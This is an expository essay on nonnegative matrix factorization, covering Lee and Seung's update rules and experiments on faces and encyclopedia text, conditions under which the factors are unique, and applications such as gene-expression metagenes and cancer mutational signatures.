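Here the division and the multiplication by the fraction are entrywise, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For a single image x with reconstruction x̂, the first rule multiplies the weight of component w by (w·x)/(w·x̂), the ratio of the component's match with the image to its match with the reconstruction.

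For the two-pixel image (3,1) with components (1,0) and (1,1), the starting code (1,1) gives the reconstruction (2,1), with a squared error of 1.

| Component | Match to image | Match to reconstruction | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1,1) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |

The new reconstruction is (2.83, 1.33), and the squared error falls to about 0.14. The exact code is (2, 1), so the second weight has moved away from its final value. This happened because both components cover the first pixel, which was too faint, and the rule raised both weights to correct it. A second update gives weights of (1.59, 1.28) and an error of about 0.10, so progress is already slow even in this small case.

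### Why the error never rises

Ordinary gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error, because a step that is too large can raise it. The multiplicative rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, and the steps aren't small. Lee and Seung proved that the rule still never raises the error, using a simpler function that is never below the error.

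In the example, let a and b be the changes in the two weights, starting from (1,1). The squared error is then

E = 1 − 2a − 2b + a² + 2ab + 2b²

The term 2ab means that the best change in one weight depends on the change in the other. The simpler function removes that term and makes the squared terms larger:

B = 1 − 2a − 2b + 2a² + 3b²

The difference B − E is (a − b)², which can't be negative, so B is never below E. The two are equal at the current code, where a and b are both zero. B is also easy to minimize one weight at a time, and its minimum is at a = ½ and b = ⅓, which is exactly the multiplicative update. B is 0.167 there, so the error E can't be higher than that, and it is 0.139.

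The same reasoning works for any number of components. For each pair of components, the gap between the two functions includes the product of their overlap, their current weights, and the squared difference between the proportional changes in those weights. This product cannot be negative if the components and weights are nonnegative, so the proof depends on the nonnegativity constraint. Swapping W and H gives the same guarantee for the components. For the Poisson objective, Lee and Seung used a different upper bound in the same way.

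Even if the error never rises, it may stop falling before it reaches its lowest possible value. For example, if the image is the single number 1 and must be written as a product of two numbers, 2 × ½ and ½ × 2 both fit exactly, but the point halfway between them gives 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, which doesn't fit. When the error is higher between solutions like this, an algorithm that never raises the error can end in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. According to *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), a guide to the proofs, the rules find local rather than global minima.

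The proof shows that the error falls steadily, but Lin points out in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that this doesn't imply the algorithm reaches a local minimum. A weight can get stuck at zero. In the two-pixel example, if the first weight starts at zero, multiplication keeps it there. The second weight goes to 2, and the error stays at 2 although raising the first weight would lower it. Starting with positive numbers avoids exact zeros, but a weight can still shrink toward zero.

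Lin changed the rule so that a weight at or near zero can grow again, and proved that any point the algorithm settles on meets the basic conditions for a local minimum. On 2,429 face images of 361 pixels each, with 49 components, the modified rule reached a slightly worse objective after 50 seconds, 918 compared with 907 for the original.

### Faces

By the time of the *Nature* paper, PCA was a well-known way to represent faces. Sirovich and Kirby had shown in 1987 that about 40 components could describe 115 pictures of white men with an error of about 2%. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, used this idea to identify people. They applied centered PCA to training pictures, computed a new picture's weights on the resulting components, called eigenfaces, and looked for the known person with the closest weights. A picture that the eigenfaces couldn't reconstruct well was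 probably not a face.

Each eigenface looks like a ghostly face that departs from plain gray where the training faces differ. Turk and Pentland said that eigenfaces didn't have to correspond to eyes, ears or noses. This didn't matter for recognition, because they only had to compare weights and didn't need to name the components.

Lee and Seung compared PCA, vector quantization and NMF on 2,429 frontal face images, each 19×19 pixels, using 49 components per method. The two NMF factors contain about 137,000 numbers, compared with 877,000 in the original table, so the components have to capture patterns that many faces share. They ran the NMF updates 500 times from a random start, although the algorithm had mostly settled after 50.

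Vector quantization produced 49 whole faces. PCA produced eigenfaces and used all of them for every picture. NMF produced small patches that resemble mouths, noses and other facial parts, often with several versions of the same part in different positions or shapes. Because the patches were small and each face used only some of them, both the components and the codes contained many zeros.

The evidence that these patches are parts is that they look like parts. Lee and Seung printed all 49 for readers to judge, but they didn't ask viewers to label the patches independently or count how many matched a particular part. The way they prepared the images probably helped produce such patches. They aligned the faces by hand, so a nose fell on roughly the same pixels each time. They also rescaled each image to a mean and standard deviation of 0.25 and set negative values to zero. This made every pixel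 more than one standard deviation below the mean exactly zero, and these zeros limit which nonnegative components can fit. On some other collections of faces, later researchers got components that spread over the whole face.

### Words in an encyclopedia

For the text experiment, each column of X held the word counts of one article from the Grolier encyclopedia. The data covered 30,991 articles and a vocabulary of 15,276 words, after Lee and Seung removed the 430 most common words. They used 200 components. Each component has one frequency for each vocabulary word, and they showed each component by listing its eight most frequent words.

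One component included the words "court", "government", "council", "supreme", "constitutional" and "justice". Another included "president", "senate", "congress" and "elected". A third was about flowers and plants, and a fourth was about disease. NMF gave the article on the Constitution of the United States high weights on the first two components and no weight on the other two. Vector quantization would have assigned the article a single topic. PCA would have given it weights on every topic, some of them negative, and a negative weight on a topic such as flowers is hard to interpret.

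The word "lead" was frequent in two components, in one alongside "metal", "copper" and "steel" and in the other alongside "person", "rules" and "law". Lee and Seung concluded that NMF had separated two meanings of the word. NMF can do this because the expected count of "lead" in an article is the sum of the contributions from all the components, and the components' weights depend on the article's other words. If an article uses "copper" and "steel" often, the metal component contributes most of the expected count of "lead".

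The component in which "lead" is a metal is easy to name. The other "lead" component is harder, because its top words also include "example", "time" and "people", and a reader has to pick out "rules" and "law" to guess that "lead" refers to leadership. Even the clearer lists contain words that a reader must ignore, such as "culture" in the list about courts. Lee and Seung showed only a few of the 200 components, so their examples are enough to establish that such components can occur, but not how common they are. Systematic tests of topics on human readers came a decade later.

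### Why not independent components?

Independent component analysis (ICA) had extracted local edges from photographs of nature, so it was an obvious alternative to NMF for faces. Lee and Seung gave two reasons for preferring NMF, one for each way of applying ICA.

The first way is to make the weights independent, as Bell and Sejnowski did. Lee and Seung report that on faces this produces components that cover the whole face. They argue that independence is the wrong assumption for parts, because parts tend to occur together. A picture with a nose nearly always has a mouth too, so the weights of a nose component and a mouth component can't be independent.

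The second way makes the component images, rather than the weights, independent of one another. The components then cover smaller areas, but every face combines all of them, with contributions that cancel one another. A person could perhaps name such a component on its own, but would still have trouble saying what it contributes to a particular face. Lee and Seung considered zeros in both the component images and the weights essential to a parts-based representation.

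This is a good argument against assuming independence, but NMF does not model how parts depend on one another, because it makes no assumption about which weights go together. In the digit experiment, Lee and Seung assigned each test image to the digit whose components reconstructed it best. With 25 components per digit, the nonnegative method misclassified 138 of 2,007 images, compared with 111 for PCA. One reason was that the strokes learned from nines could also be added up to make some sevens. The codes for those sevens differed from the codes for real nines, but the method had no way to rule them out.

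Lee and Seung acknowledged this limit in 1999, writing that NMF learns nothing about the "syntactic" relationships between parts. They also thought it would probably fail to find parts in some collections of images, such as those of highly articulated objects or objects seen from very different viewpoints. An NMF component is a fixed pattern of pixels, so an arm that bends needs a new component for each position. Even the aligned faces had needed several versions of the mouth. For harder cases, Lee and Seung thought models with several layers of hidden variables would probably be necessary.

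They also did not claim that nonnegativity is enough to produce parts, even in such models. It wasn't enough in one version of their digit experiment, which kept every component and weight nonnegative but also required the weights for each image to add up to 1. Each reconstruction was then a weighted average of the components, so it couldn't be a whole assembled from several pieces at full strength. The components for the digit 2 came out as templates of the whole digit instead of strokes.

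## From 2001: when nonnegative factors are the true parts

When Lee and Seung applied NMF to faces, they got components that looked like mouths and noses. In 2001 Li and colleagues applied it to the ORL database, whose photographs are less well aligned, and got components that spread over the whole face. Hoyer repeated both experiments in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004) and got the same results. Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the alignment, which is plausible because a fixed pattern of pixels can't match a nose whose position changes from one photograph to the next.

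Hoyer also described NMF failing on photographs of nature, where sparse coding finds small striped edges. He filtered the photographs to keep only local contrast and, because NMF can't take negative numbers, gave each pixel two entries, one for positive contrast and one for negative. The components were round blobs with no preferred angle.

### Setting the sparseness by hand

NMF usually produces sparse factors, but only as a side effect, so the analyst has no control over how sparse they are. Hoyer's remedy was to make sparseness a setting. He scored a vector x with n entries by

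sparseness(x) = (√n − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) / √(x₁² + … + xₙ²)) / (√n − 1)

For (3,1,0,0), the entries add up to 4 and the square root of the sum of squares is √10, or about 3.16. Their ratio is about 1.26. Since √n is 2, the score is (2 − 1.26)/1, or about 0.74. A vector with a single nonzero entry scores 1, and a vector whose entries are all equal scores 0. The left part from the four-pixel example, (1,1,0,0), scores 0.59.

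The analyst can fix this score for the components, for the weights, or for both. For the weights, the score applies to one component's weights across all the images, so a high score means each component appears in few images. After each small step that lowers the reconstruction error, the algorithm replaces every constrained vector with the closest nonnegative vector that has the required score.

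Suppose the analyst wants (3,1,0,0) to score 0.9. If its length stays at 3.16, its entries must add up to 3.48 instead of 4. The algorithm first lowers all four entries equally to reach the new sum. It then moves directly away from the point where all entries are equal until the length is 3.16 again, which gives (3.03, 0.87, −0.21, −0.21). It sets the two negative entries to zero, repeats the procedure with the other two, and gets (3.14, 0.33, 0, 0). In Hoyer's tests, the algorithm never took more than ten rounds, even for vectors with 10,000 entries.

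The table shows what he got from different settings.

| Images | Constrained factor | Score | Resulting components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned faces | Components | 0.8 | Facial parts, as in ordinary NMF |
| Aligned faces | Components | 0.2 | Patterns across the face |
| Aligned faces | Weights | 0.8 | Whole faces, as in vector quantization |
| ORL faces | Components | 0.75 | Local parts |
| Natural photographs | Weights | 0.85 | Edges and lines at various angles |

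On the aligned faces, the same score of 0.8 gives parts when it applies to the components and whole faces when it applies to the weights, because a component that may appear in only a few images has to account for more of each one. On natural photographs, however, constraining the weights turns the blobs into edges. An extension of NMF that Li and colleagues had designed for ORL found local parts there, but Hoyer reports that it didn't find edges in natural photographs.

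Hoyer concluded that the experimenter has to decide which factor to constrain. For example, a doctor who assumes that most diseases are rare but that each causes many symptoms would constrain the weights and leave the components free. This is reasonable advice, but it weakens any claim to have discovered parts. The local components on ORL appeared partly because Hoyer required each component to concentrate on few pixels. The photographs still determined which pixels were grouped together, and the result didn't depend much on the exact score.

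### Two exact answers

Even a perfect fit may not determine the parts. The mixed images (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2) have two exact factorizations, one into the left and right parts and one into the images themselves. Adding a third image, (2,2,2,2), doesn't rule out either one.

| Image | Weights on left and right | Weights on the first two images |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2,1,1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1,1,2,2) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
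| (2,2,2,2) | (2, 2) | (⅔, ⅔) |

Both factorizations are nonnegative and have zero error, so a better algorithm or more computing time can't decide between them.

The elementary rotations of Paatero and colleagues connect the two answers. Adding r times the right part to the left part makes the first component (1,1,r,r). To leave the images unchanged, each image's weight on the right part must fall by r times its weight on the left part. For the three images, the weights on the right part become 1 − 2r, 2 − r and 2 − 2r. Any r from 0 to ½ is allowed, since a larger r makes the first of these weights negative and a negative r gives the component negative entries. At ½ the component is (1,1,½,½), which is half the first image. Adding two-thirds of this component to the right part then gives a multiple of the second image.

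Zeros rule out these moves. Suppose the collection also contains (2,2,0,0), which has no right part. Its weight on the right part would become −2r, and weights can't be negative, so r must be zero. An image of the right part alone rules out the other move in the same way.

A factorization with k components has k² − k elementary rotations, one for each ordered pair. A rotation that adds a positive or negative multiple of component B to component A is impossible if some image contains A but not B and some pixel belongs to B but not A. If the zeros in the two factors meet this condition for every ordered pair, no elementary rotation is possible.

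Paatero and colleagues warned that this still doesn't prove uniqueness, because several rotations together may succeed where each fails alone. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, give an example of this from Laurberg and colleagues. It has three components, six images and six pixels. With entries doubled to avoid fractions, the codes of the six images are the six orderings of (2,1,0), and so are the component brightnesses at the six pixels. The zeros block every elementary rotation, but replacing every entry x by 2 − x in both factors leaves the images unchanged. For instance, if a pixel has component brightnesses (1,2,0) and the image has code (2,1,0), the pixel's brightness is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. After the replacement, these become (1,0,2) and (0,1,2), and the brightness is 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. Each component is now dark where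 it was bright, so a person would name it differently.

### Cones and the Swimmer

Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) treated the question geometrically. An image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and nonnegative images lie in the corner of that space where every coordinate is zero or more, called the positive orthant. The nonnegative mixtures of k components form a cone whose tip is the all-black image and whose edges are the components. An exact factorization is therefore a cone with k edges that contains all the images and lies inside the orthant. The factorization is unique if only one such cone exists.

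For the four-pixel images, the left half's share of the total brightness gives each image's position between the edges of the cone. The three images have shares of ⅔, ⅓ and ½, while the left part has a share of 1 and the right part a share of 0. Two components fit the images if one has a share between ⅔ and 1 and the other a share between 0 and ⅓. The solution would be unique only if one image had a share of 1 and another had a share of 0.

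Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorization is unique for collections that satisfy three conditions:

- Every image is a sum of several parts, and each part appears in one of several positions.
- For each part in each position there is a pixel that only this part in this position lights up. They called this condition separability.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

Each part in each position counts as a component. The proof uses the images that lack a given component, which all lie on the face of the cone opposite that component. If enough of these images point in different directions, they determine the face, so any other cone that fits must have the same face. If this holds for every component, the whole cone is fixed.

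Pan and Doshi-Velez found that the theorem also needs at least three positions per part. With two parts in two positions each, there are four components and only four images, so the images themselves can serve as the components. Each component is missing from only two images, but three are needed to determine a face.

To test the theory, Donoho and Stodden drew the Swimmer, a stick figure on a 32×32-pixel grid. It has a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each, and each limb can be in four positions. The combinations make 256 images, and each of the 16 limb positions is missing from 192 of them. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them.

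The torso violates the rules because it never moves. Every image contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so if the components for all four positions of one limb include the torso, the factorization still reproduces every image exactly. The same is true if the positions of one limb include 30% of the torso's brightness and those of another include 70%. Pan and Doshi-Velez analyzed a smaller collection with one constant pixel and found infinitely many exact factorizations, one for each way of dividing the pixel between two parts. Removing the constant pixels before the analysis solves the problem. Adding a seventeenth component for the torso wouldn't, because the limb components could still include any share of it.

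The Swimmer shows that NMF can find true parts when someone has designed the collection to have them. The third condition is hard to meet outside such a test, because an object with ten parts, each with four possible positions, would need 4¹⁰ images, or about a million.

### Finding the factors

A unique answer may still be hard to find. Stephen Vavasis proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. Without the nonnegativity constraint, the same factorization is easy to compute. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, showed that for any fixed number of components the running time can be a power of the size of the table, but the exponent in their bound for the general problem grows quickly and is already 72 for three components. They also showed that the exponent must grow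 at least roughly in proportion to the number of components, unless 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, is much easier than computer scientists generally believe.

These results concern the worst case. Arora and colleagues also found that separability alone makes the problem easy. In a collection of documents, separability means that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in that topic and no other. An anchor word's counts across the documents are then proportional to the weights of its topic. If we scale each word's counts to add up to 1, every other word's counts are a weighted average of the anchor words' counts. The algorithm therefore looks for words whose scaled counts are not a weighted average of other words' scaled counts. These words give H, and solving for W is then straightforward. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of words, documents and topics, and a version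 of the algorithm tolerates small amounts of noise.

In the four-pixel images, the first pixel has the values (2,1,2) across the three images and the third has (1,2,2). These are the weights on the left and right parts, so the algorithm finds the two parts. But an analyst could equally assume that each component appears alone in at least one image, and look for images that aren't mixtures of other images. This search gives (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2). Each assumption leads to a unique answer, but the two answers differ, so the analyst has to choose between them using knowledge of how the images arose.

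In *Intersecting Faces*, Ge and Zou (2015) accepted that anchor words may exist in some collections of documents, but considered separability unlikely in engineering and biomedical data. They proposed a weaker condition, in which a combination of words, rather than a single word, identifies each topic. It requires that for any two components A and B, some data point contains A but not B. This is the same pattern of zeros that blocks elementary rotations from one side. Ge and Zou proved that a factorization with the smallest possible volume must have this pattern, and gave a fast algorithm for cases where enough data points also lie on the faces of the cone.

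### Scattered codes

In 2014, Huang and colleagues proved a more general result, which Gillis and Luce (2024) restate in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*. The factorization is unique if both factors are "sufficiently scattered". With three components, we can picture this condition by scaling each code so that its weights add up to 1, which places the codes in a triangle. A code at a corner contains only one component, and a code on an edge lacks one. Separability of the codes would require a data point at every corner. The scattered condition requires only that the shape spanned by the codes contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and that the circle touch the shape's boundary only where it touches the triangle's edges.

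The example from Laurberg and colleagues just misses this condition. The six orderings of (2,1,0) form a regular hexagon whose sides all touch the circle. Because the hexagon is regular, the triangle still encloses it after half a turn, and the rotated triangle corresponds to the components that are dark where the originals are bright. If both factors use the six orderings of (4,1,0) instead, the codes lie closer to the corners, so the rotated triangle no longer contains them and the factorization is unique.

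In this last example, every pixel of every image is brighter than zero. Donoho and Stodden had argued that such data never have a unique factorization, because one can always shrink the positive orthant a little and still enclose the data. That argument assumes as many components as pixels, but this example has three components and six pixels. Uniqueness depends on the factors containing zeros, even if the images contain none.

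For k components, the circle becomes a ball, and the codes h inside it satisfy

h₁ + … + hₖ ≥ √(k − 1) × √(h₁² + … + hₖ²)

Donoho and Stodden had already used a cone of this shape as an example of data that have a unique factorization without filling the whole orthant. The condition implies that each component is absent from at least k − 1 data points. Applied to the other factor, it also implies that each component is zero at k − 1 or more pixels.

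### The smallest volume

Often the codes contain many zeros but the components do not. If a component is the spectrum of light reflected from a field, for example, it has some brightness at every wavelength. Analysts then add a rule for choosing among the exact factorizations, usually that the components should enclose the data as tightly as possible. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, trace this idea to analytical chemistry and to hyperspectral imaging, which records how strongly each spot on the ground reflects many wavelengths.

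With three components and codes that add up to 1, the rule selects the smallest triangle that contains the data. If the true codes are sufficiently scattered and the data contain no noise, this triangle is the true one. The proof doesn't need the components to be nonnegative, so the method is a semi-NMF, a factorization in which only the codes must be nonnegative. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) spreads the codes as widely as possible instead. The two approaches are equivalent for data without noise, and the answer is unique under the same condition.

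The rule can also give the wrong answer. On the four-pixel images, the tightest fit has brightness shares of ⅓ and ⅔, so the components are the first two images. If the images came from a left and a right lamp, those components would be wrong. The true codes (2,1), (1,2) and (2,2) aren't scattered enough, because neither lamp shines alone in any image.

For any amount of noise, however small, there are data whose true codes are sufficiently scattered but whose minimum-volume solution is far from the truth. Barbarino and colleagues therefore studied stricter versions of the condition, in which the codes must contain a larger ball, or as much of it as lies inside the triangle. The strictest version is separability, in which the codes must fill the triangle. They proved that under any of these stricter conditions, if the noise is low enough, minimum volume recovers the true components with an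 error at most proportional to the square root of the noise. As the data approach the original scattered condition, the noise allowed by the theorem shrinks to zero. This settles a long-standing question in principle, but the bounds contain unspecified constants, so an analyst can't use them to decide whether a particular dataset is clean enough.

### Newer conditions

Each of these conditions is either sufficient or necessary, but not both. For example, scattered codes and components guarantee a unique factorization, but data without them may still have one. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) present what they describe as the first condition that is both necessary and sufficient, for a form of semi-NMF. A small network uses a linear map plus an offset to turn each data point into nonnegative activations, and must reconstruct the data exactly from them. Of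 the networks that do this, they consider those with the smallest sum of squared activations and squared connection weights.

Earlier work assumed that the true sources enter the data along perpendicular directions. In that case the best network gives each source its own units if the sources' values fill a box well enough, and otherwise mixes the sources. Dorrell and colleagues allowed the directions to overlap. The penalty on connection weights then draws the codes of overlapping sources together, so the network may mix sources it would have separated if their directions were perpendicular, and in some cases separate sources it would have mixed. The exact condition for separation depends on the covariances and minimum values of the true sources and on how much their directions overlap. A neuroscientist who has chosen the sources can calculate all of these, but someone with only the data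 can't.

Other recent work extends uniqueness results to tables with three or more dimensions, such as words by documents by months. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) builds on separability and the scattered condition to analyze decompositions of such tables. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives a condition that uses nonnegativity directly. This condition shows that some decompositions are unique among nonnegative ones even when an earlier test, based on the dimensions of the factors, fails. The improvement over that test is largest when the factors are sparse. For an ordinary two-dimensional table, the new condition reduces to a classical one for NMF.

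### What an analyst can check

Only someone who already knows the parts can check whether a collection contains every combination of their positions. The zero patterns in computed factors are much easier to check. An analyst can check, for every pair of components, whether some data point contains the first but not the second, and whether some measurement involves the first but not the second. According to a theorem of Huang and colleagues that Pan and Doshi-Velez restate, a factorization that fails this check for any pair isn't unique. Passing it for every pair doesn't guarantee uniqueness.

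The scattered condition is NP-hard to check. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) reports that randomly generated codes satisfy it with very high probability if each component is absent from k − 1 data points. In simulations by Gillis and Luce, however, many random codes failed the condition when there were only five data points per component, even though the codes were very sparse.

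Gillis and Luce also showed that the exact check is often feasible. They first run an easier test of whether mixing the data's codes can produce every code that lacks one component and has equal amounts of the others. If the codes pass, a general-purpose optimization program searches for violations of the full condition. With 20 components, the program often reached its five-minute limit, but hyperspectral images usually have fewer than ten. Gillis and Luce computed minimum-volume factorizations of five widely used images and tested the resulting codes.

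| Image | Components | Zeros in the codes | Easier test | Full condition | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 3 | 40% | failed | failed | 0.0 |
| Terrain | 4 | 40% | passed | failed | 2 |
| Jasper Ridge | 4 | 45% | passed | passed | 0.5 |
| Urban | 6 | 50% | passed | passed | 9 |
| San Diego airport | 7 | 53% | passed | passed | 14 |

For the last three images, no other minimum-volume factorization gives the same reconstruction. This guarantee applies to the reconstruction WH, not to the noisy measurements, and it holds only for the assumed number of components and under the minimum-volume criterion. If an analyst used a penalty or a setting like Hoyer's to create zeros in the codes, passing the test shows that the factorization is unique given those zeros, but the zeros still need separate justification.

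Paatero and colleagues found that, with noisy data, components that no exact rotation can change may still shift considerably if the analyst accepts a slightly worse fit. They measure fit with a weighted error Q, to which each measurement should add about 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if a rotation creates ten new zeros and raises Q by less than ten, the rotated components are also an acceptable solution.

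When the solution isn't unique, the analyst can report the whole range of solutions instead of one. Neymeyr and Sawall, in *On the Set of Solutions of the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Problem*, describe how chemists do this. Their example is a simulated reaction in which substance A turns into B and B turns into C, while an instrument records the mixed spectrum at many moments. They compute every spectrum that occurs in at least one exact nonnegative factorization. With three substances, each possible spectrum corresponds to a point in a plane, so a chemist can see the range as a set of regions. The chemist then uses other knowledge to rule out candidates, for instance those that would require a substance's concentration to rise and fall more than once. For the four-pixel images, the same approach gives two intervals of brightness shares, from 0 to ⅓ and from ⅔ to 1, and someone who knows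 that each lamp lights only one half can pick 0 and 1.

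## From 2004: scientific components checked against known causes

Even if data have only one nonnegative factorization, its components may not be the causes an analyst takes them for. In *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, Armstrong (1967) tested how well plausible names for factors match the truth by analyzing objects whose underlying dimensions he already knew. He invented an analyst, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 metal boxes but knows nothing about geometry or metals. Swift's staff measure 11 properties of each box. Six of these can be calculated with simple formulas from the other five, which are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

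Swift applies PCA and keeps the three components that each account for more variance than a single measurement does. He then rotates them to bring many of their entries, called loadings, close to zero, as factor analysts had done since Thurstone. He names each component based on the measurements whose loadings are at least 0.70 in absolute value.

| Swift's name | Measurements with large loadings |
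|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

The three components accounted for 90.7% of the variance but merged thickness with width and density with cost. When Swift kept four components, he got separate ones for thickness, width and length, but he had no theoretical reason to prefer four. When he added nine more properties, such as hardness and melting point, he got five components, which he named impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

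Preacher and MacCallum (2003) replied in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* that Swift's choices were at fault rather than factor analysis. Swift had forced his components to be uncorrelated, but the boxes' dimensions were correlated because Armstrong's rules made every box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. Preacher and MacCallum allowed correlated factors and used a model that separates variation shared among measurements from variation specific to each one. They kept the factors that accounted for more variation than random data would produce, and found four: thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost.

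This is much closer to the truth, so Armstrong's example is stronger evidence against careless factor analysis than against factor analysis in general. But density and cost still shared a factor, partly because Swift had so few measurements of either. Volume and surface area also depend on products of the dimensions, which a weighted sum of factors can only approximate.

### Choosing the number of components by repetition

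Analysts of real data don't have Armstrong's list of true dimensions. Gene expression studies, for example, measure how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample, and nobody knows in advance how many components to look for. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, used NMF to reduce the genes to a few "metagenes", each a nonnegative pattern of gene activity. Assigning each sample to its most heavily weighted metagene gives one group per component.

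Brunet and colleagues chose the rank by repeating NMF from different random starts, reasoning that well-defined groups should keep the same samples from run to run. According to *bioNMF*, a description of software for the method, each run yields a table with a 1 for every pair of samples in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. Averaging these tables over many runs gives the consensus matrix.

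The cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree of nested groups fits the consensus matrix. Subtracting each consensus entry from 1 gives a distance between two samples. A clustering algorithm then builds the tree by repeatedly joining the closest samples or groups. The height at which it first joins two samples is their distance in the tree. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between the original distances and the tree distances.

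Suppose there are three tumors, A, B and C, and two components. If every run puts A with B and leaves C alone, the tree reproduces the distances exactly and the correlation is 1. If B joins A in half the runs and C in the other half, the tree can no longer reproduce the distances exactly.

| Pair | Share of runs together | Distance | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ½ | ½ | ½ |
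| B and C | ½ | ½ | ¾ |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | ¾ |

Here the algorithm joined A and B first, then added C at its average distance from the two. The correlation is only 0.5. According to *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization*, Brunet and colleagues suggested choosing the smallest rank at which the correlation starts to fall, and 30 to 50 runs per rank are enough to find that rank.

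A repeatable answer can still be wrong. PCA has no random start, so Swift would find compactness every time he analyzed the same boxes. Preacher and MacCallum repeated his procedure on a reconstruction of the data and got nearly the same three components. *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models*, a study of human tumors grown in mice, used a stricter rule, choosing the rank at which the real data outperformed shuffled data by the largest margin. This guards against stability that shuffled data would also produce, but it doesn't identify what makes the genes in a metagene active together.

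### Mutational signatures

Cancer researchers could go further by exposing living cells to a suspected cause and checking whether the expected component, called a mutational signature, appeared. Ultraviolet light, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair each tend to change particular letters of DNA that have particular neighboring letters, so a tumor's mutations are a mixed record of what its cells have gone through.

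The data matrix has one column per tumor and 96 rows, one for each type of single-letter change. The letters pair up across the two strands of DNA, C with G and A with T, so a change from C to A on one strand is also a change from G to T on the other. Counting each such pair once leaves six changes. Each can have any of four letters before it and any of four after it, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types. In X ≈ WH, each column of W is a signature, which gives the share of each type of change, and each column of H lists how many of one tumor's mutations come from each signature. As with pollution sources, the entries of W and H can't be negative.

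*Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* (2012) estimated that five signatures were present. *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013) set out a general method that treats the task as blind source separation, in which an analyst sees only mixtures and must recover both the sources and their proportions. That year, Alexandrov and others applied NMF to millions of mutations and found more than 20 signatures. By 2023 the catalog listed 60 signatures of single-letter changes, according to *Dissection of Cancer Mutational Signatures with Individual Components of Cigarette Smoking*.

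Researchers linked some of these signatures to tobacco based on patients' smoking histories, the tissue type and knowledge of how tobacco chemicals damage DNA. Later studies could name their signatures by comparing them with published ones, but those names are only as reliable as the evidence for the published signatures. For example, *Mutational signatures and the genomic landscape of betel quid chewing‐associated tongue carcinoma* extracted three signatures from tongue cancers and compared them with 30 published ones.

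Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019) produced that evidence experimentally in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*. They exposed human stem cells to 79 agents, including chemicals, drugs and radiation, usually at a dose toxic to about half the cells. They then grew colonies from single cells, so that each colony's cells shared the mutations of one ancestor, and sequenced the DNA of 324 colonies. Control cells also acquired about 245 single-letter changes each from growing in the laboratory. After subtracting this background, Kucab and colleagues found distinct signatures of single-letter changes for 41 of the 79 agents.

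They compared these with signatures from tumors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two signatures have the same proportions and 0 if they share no type of change.

| Agent applied to cells | Signature found in tumors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sunlight | Cancers linked to ultraviolet light | 0.94 |
| Aristolochic acid I, a plant toxin | Urinary tract cancers in exposed patients | 0.99 |
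| Six compounds related to those in tobacco smoke | Lung cancer linked to smoking | 0.84 to 0.95 |

This agreement is strong evidence because the laboratory signatures came from subtracting a measured background, so they don't share NMF's assumptions. The matches also don't depend on one type of cell, since *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* (2018) reports that sunlight, aristolochic acid and the tobacco chemical benzo[a]pyrene had given corresponding results in mouse cells.

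A match alone doesn't identify the agent, however. Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, which is in the same chemical family as benzo[a]pyrene, left a signature similar to the one aristolochic acid leaves in liver and kidney cancers. Kucab and colleagues attribute the similarity to both chemicals binding to the DNA letter A, rather than to patients' exposure to dibenzo[a,l]pyrene. A doctor therefore also needs some reason to think a patient was exposed to aristolochic acid before blaming it for the cancer.

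The chemotherapy drug temozolomide left a signature in the stem cells that differed from the one researchers had associated with it in brain tumors. Kucab and colleagues suggest that the way stem cells repair DNA may have shaped the signatures of temozolomide and related chemicals. If so, a signature reflects both the damage and the cell's response to it, and one agent can leave different signatures in different tissues.

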